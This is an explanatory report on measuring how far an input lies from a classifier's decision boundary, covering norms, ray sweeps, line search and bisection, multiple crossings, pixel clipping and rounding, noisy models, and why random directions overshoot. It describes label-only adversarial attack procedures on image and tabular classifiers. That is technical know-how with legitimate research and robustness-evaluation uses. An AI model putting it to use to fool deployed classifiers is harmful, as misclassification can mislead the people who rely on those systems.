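# Estimating the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary by ray sweeps and line search

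## What the distance to a decision boundary is

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image or the facts in a loan application, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers, including neural networks, compute a score for each label and return the label with the highest score. The inputs that receive the same label form that label's decision region. The decision boundary is the surface where regions meet and where the two highest scores are equal. The distance from an input to the nearest point on this surface is the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the label.

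Suppose a classifier computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 12 from two input features, x₁ and x₂. It returns label A when the score is positive and label B when it is negative. Its decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 12. The input (1, 1) scores −5 and gets label B, while (2, 2) scores 2 and gets label A.

Much of the interest in this distance comes from adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input that alter its label and are often too small for a person to notice. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) defined a classifier's robustness at an input as the size of the smallest such change, and compared image classifiers by their average robustness. The distance is also useful for auditing. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, looked for the smallest change that would reverse a decision about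 a person. In their example, a model would refuse bail to an unemployed 40-year-old man with two prior arrests, and the nearest case it would release is an unemployed 45-year-old with one prior arrest. Other researchers want to flag fragile predictions in a running system or learn the shape of the boundary.

### Perturbations and norms

A perturbation δ lists the change to each coordinate of the input, and a norm measures the size of δ as a single number. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change in any coordinate, ignoring sign. For δ = (0.3, −0.4), the L2 norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 and the L∞ norm is 0.4.

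The norms nearly agree when an input has only two coordinates, but they can differ greatly when it has thousands, so a distance means very little unless its norm is stated. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 8/255 gives an L∞ norm of about 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 1.74. Changing only one number by 0.5 gives 0.5 in both norms. The faint overall shift is therefore the larger perturbation in L2 and the smaller one in L∞. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) accordingly gives a different standard reference size for tests on CIFAR-10 in each norm, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞.

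The distance also depends on which inputs are permitted. Scionis and colleagues count a perturbed image only if every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. In the two-feature example, if neither feature could exceed 1.5, then 3x₁ + 4x₂ could not exceed 10.5, and no permitted perturbation of (1, 1) would change its label.

### Rays and the directional radius

A ray starts at the input x and runs in one fixed direction d. If d has norm 1, the point x + r d lies at distance r from x. Writing f(x) for the label of x, the directional radius is

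g(d) = the smallest r > 0 for which f(x + r d) ≠ f(x),

and g(d) = ∞ if the label never changes along the ray.

There may be no smallest r at which the label changes. The scores tie exactly on the boundary, and the label may change only beyond it, so the values of r that change the label can come arbitrarily close to a limit without reaching it. For this reason, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, object to talk of the "closest" input with a different label. The limit, called the infimum, is always well defined, and Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) use it to define the directional radius in *GuidedRay*. This report uses "smallest" anyway, because no measurement of finite precision can distinguish a smallest value from an infimum.

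For the input (1, 1), which has to gain 5 points of score to reach the boundary, five directions of L2 norm 1 give these radii:

| Direction d | Score gained per unit of distance | g(d) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1.67 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 1.25 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | ∞ |
| (−1, 0) | −3 | ∞ |

The true distance is the minimum of g(d) over all directions d of norm 1. Every nonzero perturbation δ has exactly one length r = ‖δ‖ and one direction d = δ/‖δ‖, so we can find the shortest perturbation that changes the label by finding the shortest one on each ray and taking the shortest of those.

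Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) proposed this split in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* for the case where a searcher sees only labels. Labels are hard to search with because they stay constant almost everywhere and then jump. The directional radius g(d) is a real number that usually changes only a little when the direction d turns slightly, so a search can improve it step by step. Finding g(d) for a given d is a problem in one variable, however large the input. Nearly all the difficulty is in finding the best d, which for a CIFAR-10 image means searching a sphere of 3,071 dimensions.

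A search may cover only some directions. Yuan and colleagues, who work in L∞, use only those in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. The minimum of g over a restricted set of directions is always at least the true distance.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier with two labels, the score is w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and w·x is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Along a ray the score changes at the constant rate w·d per unit of distance. A ray that heads towards the boundary therefore reaches it at

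g(d) = |w·x + b| / |w·d|.

The numerator is the same for every ray, so the shortest radius belongs to the direction with the fastest change of score. The largest value that w·d can take over all directions of norm 1 is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*. Hence

true distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*.

The dual of the L2 norm is the L2 norm itself, because w·d is largest when d points the same way as w. For L∞, w·d is largest when each coordinate of d is +1 or −1, matching the sign of the corresponding weight, so the rate is the sum of the absolute weights, which is the L1 norm of w. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) lists the resulting formulas.

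In the example, w = (3, 4) and the score at (1, 1) is −5. The L2 distance is 5/√(9 + 16) = 1. The shortest perturbation is (0.6, 0.8), which meets the boundary at a right angle at (1.6, 1.8). The L∞ distance is 5/(3 + 4) ≈ 0.71, and the smallest perturbation in that norm adds about 0.71 to both features.

With more than two labels, the winning label has a boundary with each rival. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap in score by the norm of the difference between the two labels' weight vectors, and take the smallest result. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring label. Suppose the winning label scores 10 and two rivals score 8 and 4, with weight differences of norm 1 and 6. The boundary with the first rival is at distance 2/1 = 2, and the boundary with the second is at distance 6/6 = 1.

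For a linear classifier, the L2 distance to the boundary is a fixed multiple of the L∞ distance for every input, so changing the norm only rescales the distances. Göpfert and colleagues show that this does not hold for curved boundaries. They place points at L2 distance 1 from a parabola and find that the points' L∞ distances to it vary.

Deep networks have no comparable formula, and Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, call an exact solution infeasible for them. Treating the network as linear around the input, with the gradient of its score in place of w, can greatly underestimate the distance. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) tried this on a 12-layer network that tells ships from planes. For inputs very near the boundary, the estimate was about half the distance they found by direct search. For inputs farther away, it was in some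 cases too low by a factor of 20 or more, so the distance has to be found by search.

### What a flip proves, and what its absence does not

Suppose a search tests a point at distance 1.25 from the input and observes a flip, that is, a different label. The true distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so it is at most 1.25. This upper bound is valid however the search reached the point, though it may be loose if the ray was badly chosen or the point lies far beyond the first crossing on its ray.

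A search that finds no flip does not give a lower bound on the distance. In the example, suppose a search tests the four rays along the axes, in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), at any number of points up to a cap of 1.2. None of the points flips, because the four directional radii are 1.67, 1.25, ∞ and ∞, but the true distance is 1. The search establishes only the labels of the points it tested, and the boundary is closest in a direction between the tested rays. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that after a failed attack, the model may be robust or the search may have missed a better perturbation. A certified lower bound requires a proof that covers every point within some distance.

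Yousefzadeh and O'Leary give two examples from a network that classifies images of ships and planes. For one ship, a standard attack that looked for the label "plane" within an L2 distance of 0.5 found a flip at 0.494, while minimising the distance directly found one at 0.178. Both numbers are correct upper bounds, but treating the larger one as the distance would overstate it almost threefold. For another image, the nearest flip they found was at 2.14, and they note that a search limited to 0.5 cannot find a flip there. That assumes 2.14 is close to the true distance, since it is also an upper bound. Their minimisation problem can have several local solutions, but they are confident in their results because different solvers almost always reached the same point.

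### The robustness curve

Each distance describes only one input, so to describe a model, evaluators combine the distances of many inputs into a robustness curve, ρ(ε). This is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose true distance is greater than ε. It equals the accuracy that remains if every input can be moved by up to ε in the worst possible direction.

Suppose a model misclassifies one of five inputs without any perturbation, so that input counts as having distance 0. The other four have distances 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5. Then ρ(0) = 4/5, which is the ordinary accuracy, and ρ(0.3) = 3/5, ρ(0.5) = 2/5 and ρ(1) = 1/5. The curve is zero from ε = 1.5 onwards. "Robust accuracy" usually means the height of this curve at a single ε. The curves of two models can cross, so their robust accuracy at one ε may not show which model is more robust.

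In practice, evaluators use estimated distances in place of the true ones. If a search returns 0.6 for the input whose true distance is 0.4, the curve's value at 0.5 is 3/5 instead of 2/5. An estimate that comes from a flip is never smaller than the true distance, so the estimated curve lies on or above the true one and can make the model look more robust than it is. Göpfert and colleagues, who proposed the name, instead plot the share of errors, which rises with ε. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) do the same in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, so they describe their attacks as bounding the true curve from below.

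### Score gaps and random noise

Two other quantities are easier to obtain than the true distance and are easily confused with it. One is the gap between the highest score and the next highest, often called the logit margin. This gap is a difference between outputs, whereas the distance is measured between inputs. Multiplying the example's weights and constant by 10 changes its score at (1, 1) from −5 to −50, but the boundary doesn't move and the distance is still 1. A large gap alone therefore doesn't show how far away the boundary is.

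Within a single model, the score gap can still be informative about distance. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested whether inputs with larger gaps also lie farther from the boundary in networks trained to resist perturbations. The rank correlation between score gaps and estimated L∞ distances, which equals 1 when the two orderings agree completely, reached 0.86 for some networks and was clearly weaker for two others. Where the correlation is high, a single pass through the model can give the gaps needed to pick out the inputs that are probably closest to the boundary. Checking whether it is high for a given network still requires estimating actual distances first.

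The other quantity is the probability that random noise changes the label. For a linear classifier, if each coordinate receives independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the label of an input at L2 distance D from the boundary changes with probability exactly Φ(−D/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the example D = 1, so noise with σ = 0.5 changes the label about 2.3% of the time.

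In high dimension, the same link means that the nearest boundary can be much closer than the length of a typical noise vector. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) consider a linear model on inputs of 3,072 coordinates that errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. A typical noise vector has an L2 norm of about 5.54, so 99 out of 100 random perturbations of roughly that size leave the label unchanged. Yet the decision boundary is at distance 0.23, more than 20 times closer. When they measured trained image networks, most inputs fell near the relation for linear models, although the distances were estimates from an attack with a cap of 1.

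When the boundary is curved, distance alone no longer determines the chance that noise flips the label. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) describes inputs that are equally far from the boundary but have different chances of a flip, because the boundary bends differently near them or because the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. In the two-feature example, suppose the whole region of label A is replaced with a disc of radius 0.05 that touches the old boundary at (1.6, 1.8) from the far side. The distance from (1, 1) is still 1, but the chance that noise with σ = 0.5 flips the label drops from 2.3% to about 0.06%.

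## Measuring the distance along one direction

A search can estimate the directional radius along a fixed direction from labels alone. The usual procedure, which Cheng and colleagues give in a version with equal steps, runs as follows:

1. Divide the direction by its norm, so that r measures distance from the input.
2. Test points farther and farther out along the ray, in equal steps or by doubling the distance each time, until the label changes or the search reaches its cap.
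3. Keep the last point that had the original label and the first point that flipped.
4. Test the midpoint between them. If it flips, it replaces the outer point, and if not, it replaces the inner one. Repeat until the two points are no farther apart than a chosen tolerance.
5. Return the distance of the outer point.

The search returns the outer end of the final interval because its label differs from the input's, so its distance from the input is an upper bound on the true distance. The midpoint might still have the original label. Some gradient-guided searches also use bisection, but they bisect the radius of a ball around the input rather than a segment of a ray.

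Suppose the cap is 3.0, the step is 0.1 and the tolerance is 0.001. A sweep in equal steps needs up to 30 queries and leaves an interval of length 0.1. Seven halvings then shrink that interval to 0.0008. Bisecting the interval from 0 to 3.0 takes 12 halvings, plus one query to confirm that the label differs at the cap.

| Search | Queries to find a flip | Halvings | Most queries in total |
|---|---|---|---|
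| Equal steps of 0.1 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| Doubling from 0.1 | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Bisecting the whole interval | 1 | 12 | 13 |

When the radius on a nearby ray is known, the search can start from that value. Cheng and colleagues raise or lower it by 1% at a time until the label changes, then bisect. If the old radius was 1 and the new one is 1.03, this takes nine queries, whereas a fresh sweep in steps of 0.1 would take 18.

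Sometimes a search only has to determine which of two directions has the shorter radius. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) estimates that a bisection usually takes about 20 queries for a precision of 0.001. Its method uses about 13 queries per comparison by testing both directions at the same distance and stopping early when the label flips in only one of them. RayS, another label-only attack, skips the bisection for any direction in which the label does not flip at the shortest distance found so far.

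*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) applies outward search and bisection to tabular data. The outward search draws new random changes as it widens, so the last point with the original prediction and the first point with a different one may not lie on the same ray from the input. The bisection still ends at a point where the prediction has changed, but its distance from the input is not a directional radius.

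### Rays that cross the boundary more than once

Bisection keeps one endpoint where the predicted label is unchanged and one where it has flipped, so the ray always crosses a decision boundary between them. That crossing may not be the first one on the ray.

Suppose the label along a ray differs from the original at distances between 0.42 and 0.47, and again from 1.9 onwards. The directional radius is 0.42. A sweep at multiples of 0.1 finds the original label at both 0.4 and 0.5, so it continues and reports about 1.9, which is 4.5 times too large. A grid with a random offset would still miss the narrow interval half the time, because the interval is half as wide as the step.

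Bisecting the whole interval does worse. With a cap of 3.0, the first midpoint is 1.5 and has the original label, so the search discards everything below it, including the narrow interval. Raising the cap does not help. The first midpoint below 1.9 is always at least 0.95 and has the original label, so the search always returns about 1.9 on this ray.

A search can also miss extra crossings if it starts from a point known to have a different class and doesn't check points closer to the input. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found a case of this with their ship-and-plane network, which takes 200 wavelet coefficients summarising each image as its input. For the ship mentioned earlier, the closest "flip point" (their term for a point on the boundary) is at a distance of 0.178, and the attack's image is at 0.494. The line from the ship to the attack's image crosses the boundary much closer to the ship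 than that image is.

The two directions differ by only 12.7 degrees. If the boundary were flat near the closest flip point, the line to the attack's image would cross it at a distance of 0.178/cos 12.7°, or about 0.182. The attack had therefore found a good direction but gone too far along it. It minimises the loss for the label "plane", an objective that doesn't reward stopping at the boundary. Halving the interval between the ship and the attack's image nine times would locate a crossing to within 0.001, which would remove most of the error if the line has only one crossing.

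Searching along the gradient direction for an actual boundary crossing, instead of relying on the linear formula, gave a similar benefit. That crossing was on average 1.06 times as far from the input as the closest flip point.

### When bisection is safe

Bisection returns the directional radius, to within its tolerance, if the ray leaves the original label's region only once before the flipped end. This always holds when the region is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The regions of a linear classifier are convex. It also holds under the weaker condition that the region is star-shaped about the input, meaning that it contains the line segment from the input to each of its other points.

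Neural networks need not meet either condition. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary drew lines between all pairs of correctly classified ships in their test set, and 11% of the lines left the "ship" region and came back, crossing the boundary at least twice. The region is therefore not convex. They call it star-shaped because chains of lines inside it connect every pair of ships, but this shows only that the ships lie in one connected region, whereas bisection relies on the straight lines from the input under test. Lines between two photographs are usually much longer than the perturbations of interest, so 11% is not an estimate of how often a short ray crosses the boundary more than once.

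A denser sweep is less likely to miss a crossing. A sweep with step s finds every flipped interval that is at least s wide. With a random offset, it finds a narrower interval of width w with probability w/s. In the example, a step of 0.05 will find the interval from 0.42 to 0.47, using up to 60 queries, but it would miss an interval of width 0.01 four times out of five. No finite step can rule out all crossings without more information about the model.

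A bound on the slope of the scores provides that knowledge. Suppose the gap between the original label's score and the best rival's can change by at most L per unit of distance. If the gap at a point is m, the label cannot flip within distance m/L of that point, so the search can move ahead by m/L without jumping over a crossing. In the two-feature example from the previous section, the gap at (1, 1) is 5 and L is 5 in the L2 norm. Along the direction (1, 0), the search moves to distance 1, where the gap is 2, then to 1.4 and 1.56, and approaches the directional radius of 1.67 from below.

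This method needs scores, so a label-only search cannot use it. It also needs a usable value of L. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary bound L using each layer's weight matrices and the steepness of the activation functions, and propose using the bound to decide how finely to sample a line. A bound built up layer by layer can be far larger than the network's steepest slope, which makes the steps too small to be practical.

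*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) shows how to compute every crossing on a line exactly for networks built from piecewise-linear parts. One such part is the ReLU unit, which outputs its input when it is positive and zero otherwise. As a point moves along the line, the slope of each first-layer unit's output changes only where the unit's input passes through zero, and a simple formula gives that position. These positions cut the line into pieces, and repeating the calculation layer by layer cuts the pieces further. The scores are linear on each final piece, so solving a linear equation finds any tie between two labels.

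Sotoudeh and Thakur applied this calculation to a network that advises pilots on how to avoid collisions. On one line, the advice was "weak left" except for a stretch of "strong left" that a plot of sampled points had missed. The calculation requires the network's weights and can split a line into many pieces. On lines from a black image to CIFAR-10 images, three networks averaged about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces. Even so, the calculation often ran in seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

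### Choosing the step, the tolerance and the norm

The step should be small compared with the distances of interest, which depend on the norm. For CIFAR-10, a step of 0.1 is a fifth of the standard reference size in L2 (0.5) but more than three times the reference size in L∞ (8/255). The first query of an L∞ sweep with that step would already lie beyond the range of interest.

The tolerance matters less for the result, because each extra halving takes only one query. A tolerance of 0.001 adds at most 0.2% to a radius of 0.5. Some attacks need a much finer tolerance. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the labels of random points around the endpoint of each bisection to estimate which way the boundary faces, and the estimate gets worse if that endpoint is too far from the boundary. For an input with n coordinates, they set the tolerance to n^(−3/2) times the starting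 distance in L2 and n^(−2) times the starting distance in L∞, which means 18 and 24 halvings for a CIFAR-10 image.

Changing the norm multiplies the radius along a ray by a factor that depends on the ray's direction, so it can change which ray is shortest. In the two-feature example, the ray towards (0.6, 0.8) has an L2 radius of 1 and an L∞ radius of 0.8. The diagonal ray, which changes both features equally, is slightly longer in L2, at 1.01, but shorter in L∞, at 0.71.

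The L∞ version of HopSkipJumpAttack shrinks a perturbation by limiting every coordinate's change to a common maximum, rather than by bisecting along a ray. Shrinking (0.4, 0.1) to L∞ norm 0.2 in this way gives (0.2, 0.1), whereas the point on the ray would be (0.2, 0.05). The norm of a flipping perturbation found by this method is still an upper bound on the true distance, but it is not the radius along the original direction.

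### Clipping to valid pixel values

Moving along a ray from an image soon pushes some pixel values outside the permitted range of 0 to 1. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that for 7% of their images, the ray along the gradient left the set of valid images before it crossed the boundary. A search can stop there and record no flip. More often it clips, replacing each value above 1 with 1 and each value below 0 with 0. Chen and colleagues clip at every step by default.

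Clipping bends the path. For example, if an image has only two pixels, (0.9, 0.5), and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the first pixel reaches 1 at r ≈ 0.17, and from then on only the second changes. The second reaches 1 at r = 0.625, and the path stays at (1, 1) for all larger r.

The distance must therefore be measured after clipping. At r = 0.5, the unclipped point is (1.2, 0.9) and the clipped one is (1, 0.9). The real perturbation is (0.1, 0.4), which has an L2 norm of 0.41, so reporting 0.5 would overstate it by about a fifth. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, show how to choose r so that the perturbation has a desired size after clipping. If coordinate i has room cᵢ before it reaches its limit, the squared L2 norm after clipping is

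Σᵢ min(r|dᵢ|, cᵢ)².

This sum is linear in r² between the values of r at which coordinates reach their limits, so sorting the coordinates by those values gives the exact r without bisection. In the two-pixel example, a perturbation of size 0.5 requires r = 0.61.

Clipping can also make a path cross the boundary more than once where a straight ray would cross it only once. Suppose a linear classifier gives the two-pixel image the score 2x₁ − x₂ − 1.35, and the label changes when the score becomes positive. The score starts at −0.05 and rises while both pixels change, reaching zero at r = 0.125. Once the first pixel reaches 1, only the second keeps growing, so the score falls and returns to zero at r = 0.1875. The label doesn't change again on this path, and both crossings lie between 0.1 and 0.2, so a sweep at multiples of 0.1 finds no flip.

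### Rounding to 8-bit pixels

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an image made by a search has to be rounded before saving. A perturbation of L2 norm 0.1, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image with values scaled to between 0 and 1, changes each value by 0.0018. This is less than half of one level, so rounding removes the perturbation.

Rounding is especially likely to undo a flip found by bisection, because bisection stops just beyond the boundary. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) tested 20 published tools, 14 of which lost some flips to rounding. On ImageNet photographs, rounding reduced the success rate of DeepFool from 100% to 23%, and that of a label-only attack that moves along the boundary from 100% to 28%. Two other attacks lost no flips in their original form, but rounding undid 90% of their flips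 when Bu and colleagues ran them in the software library Foolbox with its default bisection between the original and the flipped image switched on.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the damage from rounding as slight, but warns that it can't be ignored when perturbations are very small. It restores the quality of a rounded image by changing one pixel value at a time. Bu and colleagues found that without this step, the success rate of the paper's L2 attack fell from 100% to 10%. With it, far more of the changed classifications survived on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and the perturbations did not grow. *DMS* (2024) instead uses the model's gradient to decide which way to round each value.

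A line search can avoid the problem by rounding each point before testing it and measuring the distance after rounding. Rounding early also tends to give shorter distances. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (*Walking on the Edge*, 2019) compared ways of rounding in a gradient-guided attack on ImageNet that computed 100 gradients per image. Rounding only at the end gave an average L2 distance of 1.43, while rounding after every iteration gave 0.32, because later iterations could compensate for the rounding. Adjusting each step in advance for the effect of rounding reduced the average to 0.28.

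### Models with random outputs

Some models can return different labels for the same input, for example because they add noise to it as a defence. With such a model, a single flip doesn't prove that the boundary is near. If 5% of answers are wrong at random, a sweep over 30 points that should all keep their label has a 79% chance of reporting at least one false flip. A bisection with 12 halvings has a 46% chance of receiving at least one wrong answer, and one wrong answer can permanently confine the search to the wrong half of the interval.

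Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, measured how noise in the returned labels affects HopSkipJumpAttack on MNIST digits. Changing 5% of the labels at random raised the median perturbation from 0.006 to 0.022, and changing 10% raised it to 0.036. The noise degrades both the bisection and the estimate of the boundary's direction. Querying each point three times and taking the majority label lowered the medians to 0.007 and 0.013, but took roughly three times as many queries in total.

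Their own method is more selective about which points it queries. It assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line, with an unknown centre, steepness and level of background noise. It starts with a range of possible values for each of the three, queries the point that should be most informative, and updates the ranges after each result. It treats the centre of the curve, where the original label is as likely as not, as the boundary. The method kept the median perturbation at 0.006 at both noise levels and used fewer than half as many queries as majority voting.

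## Sweeping random and fixed directions

Line searches along many rays give a smallest radius close to the true distance only if one of the rays points almost straight at the nearest part of the boundary. Random rays almost never point that way when the input has thousands of coordinates.

### Why random rays overshoot

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at L2 distance D from the input. Let θ be the angle between a ray and the normal, which is the direction that meets the boundary at a right angle. Moving a distance r along the ray brings the point closer to the boundary by r cos θ, so

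g(d) = D / cos θ

if cos θ is positive. Otherwise the ray never reaches the boundary.

To pick a direction uniformly at random, a search draws each coordinate from a normal distribution with mean 0 and divides the vector by its L2 norm. In n dimensions, the squared cosines between this direction and any n perpendicular axes add up to 1, and because the direction is uniform, each is 1/n on average. One of the axes can be the boundary's normal, so the typical size of its cosine with a random ray is 1/√n. That is 0.71 in two dimensions but only 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coordinates, an angle of 89 degrees. Half of all rays lead away from the boundary, and those that lead towards it typically have a radius of around D√n, which for CIFAR-10 is 55 times the true distance.

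For large n, the cosine closely follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, so the chance that none of N rays has a cosine above c is Φ(c√n)^N. For 1,000 rays, this chance is one half when c√n = 3.20, or c = 0.058. If the true distance is 0.25, the smallest of the 1,000 radii is therefore about 4.3. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of rays and adds a cap of 3.0.

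| Random rays | Median of the smallest radius | Multiple of the true distance | Chance of any flip within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 37 | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 17 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 13 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 11 | 85% |

A ray can flip within the cap of 3.0 only if its cosine with the direction to the nearest boundary point is at least 0.25/3.0 = 0.083, and only about one ray in 500,000 does. A sweep of 1,000 rays will therefore almost certainly reach the cap without a flip (a censored search), even though the boundary is only 0.25 away. Such a result can only put an upper limit on the fraction of directions that flip within the cap.

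Adding rays helps very little, because large cosines become rare so quickly. Going from a thousand rays to a million reduces the smallest radius by a third. Halving the thousand-ray radius would take about 10 billion rays, and getting within a factor of two of the true distance would take more than 10^190.

The same problem occurs with the L∞ norm. For a linear classifier with weights w, a direction d whose coordinates are all +1 or −1 overshoots the true L∞ distance by a factor of ‖w‖₁/(w·d), where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of w. If the signs of d are random and all weights have the same size, this factor is typically √n again. If the weights instead follow a normal distribution with mean 0, the factor is typically about 0.8√n, or 44 for a CIFAR-10 image.

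### How many rays a given angle requires

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* includes a theorem on the number of random ±1 directions that a search needs. To obtain at least one with a cosine of ζ or more to a given vector, with probability at least 1 − δ, it calls for

−ln(δ) · e^(Cnζ²)

directions, where C is an unspecified constant of at least 1. For a cosine of 0.1, an even chance, n = 3,072 and C = 1, this comes to 1.5 × 10¹³. (The paper prints the number as 1.5¹³, which is only about 195.)

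The normal distribution gives a much smaller number of directions. A cosine of 0.1 is 5.54 standard deviations from zero, so a random direction reaches it with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and 47 million directions are enough for an even chance. The theorem's number is over 300,000 times as large, partly because its exponent is twice as large as the proof requires. Even 47 million is discouraging, since a cosine of 0.1 still leaves the radius at ten times the true distance.

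The theorem is also too general, because it allows any vector. If the vector has only one nonzero coordinate, its cosine with every ±1 direction is exactly +0.018 or −0.018, so no number of samples will produce a cosine of 0.1. The calculation with the normal distribution applies when many coordinates contribute to the cosine.

### Random subspaces and curved boundaries

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied what happens when a search is confined to a random subspace of m dimensions and finds the shortest flipping perturbation in it. For a flat boundary, only the part of the normal that lies inside the subspace is of use, and its length is typically √(m/n). The shortest perturbation in the subspace is therefore about √(n/m) times as long as the true distance. Their theorem for linear classifiers makes this precise. If D_S is the norm of the shortest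 flipping perturbation in the subspace, then

√ζ₁ · √(n/m) · D ≤ D_S ≤ √ζ₂ · √(n/m) · D

with probability above 1 − 2(K + 1)δ for a classifier with K labels. The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and δ but not on n:

ζ₁ = 1 / (1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m)

ζ₂ = 1 / max(δ^(2/m)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m)))).

For δ = 0.05 and m of at least 250, both constants lie between 0.8 and 1.3. The bounds are much looser for m = 1, where the subspace is a line made up of two opposite rays. The theorem then bounds the radius between 0.31√n and 33√n times the true distance.

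The factor √(n/m) also shows how much a sweep loses by testing its rays separately. In the example with D = 0.25, the best of 1,000 random rays has a radius of about 4.3. Those rays span a 1,000-dimensional subspace, and the shortest flipping perturbation in that subspace has a norm of about 0.25 × √3.07 = 0.44. Finding it requires a search that combines directions.

For curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature as 1/R, where R is the largest radius such that a ball of that size can touch the boundary at any point, from either side, without crossing it. With two labels, the result carries over if

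D/R ≤ 0.2 m / (ζ₂ n).

The lower bound then falls by at most 12.5% and the upper bound rises by at most 45%. With more labels, the condition applies to the boundary with each rival label that is close enough to matter. The condition is very strict for single rays. For D = 0.25, n = 3,072 and δ = 0.05, it requires R to be about 4 million, whereas the cube of valid CIFAR-10 images has a diagonal of 55. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the factor may also hold for boundaries that bend much more.

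Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on four combinations of network and dataset. For each of 1,000 images, they drew a random subspace, estimated the shortest flipping perturbation in the subspace and in the full space, and divided the ratio of the first length to the second by √(n/m). The average should be 1 if the theory is right. It was 1.00 or 1.01 for subspaces with a quarter of the dimensions, and between 1.04 and 1.10 for subspaces with a hundredth. Both distances came from the same kind of search, so any shared tendency to overshoot would largely cancel in the ratio.

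The smallest CIFAR-10 subspace in this test had about 31 dimensions, so the test did not cover single rays. Other evidence suggests that the flat-boundary calculation is a reasonable guide for them too. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), reports that networks behave much like linear classifiers along most random directions, and that the boundary usually appears far from the input in plots of randomly chosen planes.

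### Coordinate axes

A sweep can use a fixed set of directions instead of random ones. The simplest set is the coordinate axes, each of which changes one feature. If the boundary is flat, lies at distance D, and has a unit normal with entries ν₁ to νₙ, the radius along axis i is D/|νᵢ| in whichever of the two directions leads to the boundary. The squares of the entries add up to 1, so at least one entry has size 1/√n or more, and the shortest radius is at most √n times D. For a table with ten features, this factor is at most 3.2. The result is also easy to interpret because it involves a single feature.

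Axis directions are a poor choice for images. If the entries of the boundary's normal are distributed like Gaussian draws, the best of the 6,144 axis rays for a CIFAR-10 image has a radius of about 3.8 when D = 0.25, which is no better than the best of 6,144 random rays. One pixel value can change by at most 1, so the ray leaves the valid range long before it reaches the boundary. A flip within that range would require the normal to have an entry of at least 0.25, which means that one of its 3,072 entries would account for at least 6% of its squared length.

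### Principal components and image frequencies

Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. They are useful for a sweep only if the directions of large variation are also the ones the classifier relies on.

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) tested how much the choice of direction matters on artificial data with 100 dimensions. One hidden direction determined the label, with a value of 5 for one label and −5 for the other. The other 99 directions contained only noise with standard deviation 1. For the trained network, the median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the hidden direction, 27.9 in a random three-dimensional subspace, and 102 in a three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to the hidden direction. The random-subspace distance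 was 11 times the distance along the hidden direction, whereas a flat boundary would give a factor of about √(100/3) = 5.8. Random directions can therefore overestimate the distance to the boundary by even more than the flat-boundary calculation predicts.

In these data the first principal component would be the hidden direction, because the variance is 25 along it and 1 along every other direction. If the two labels had values of 0.5 and −0.5 instead, the variance along the hidden direction would be only 0.25. The only useful direction would then be the last component, and a sweep over the first few components would miss it.

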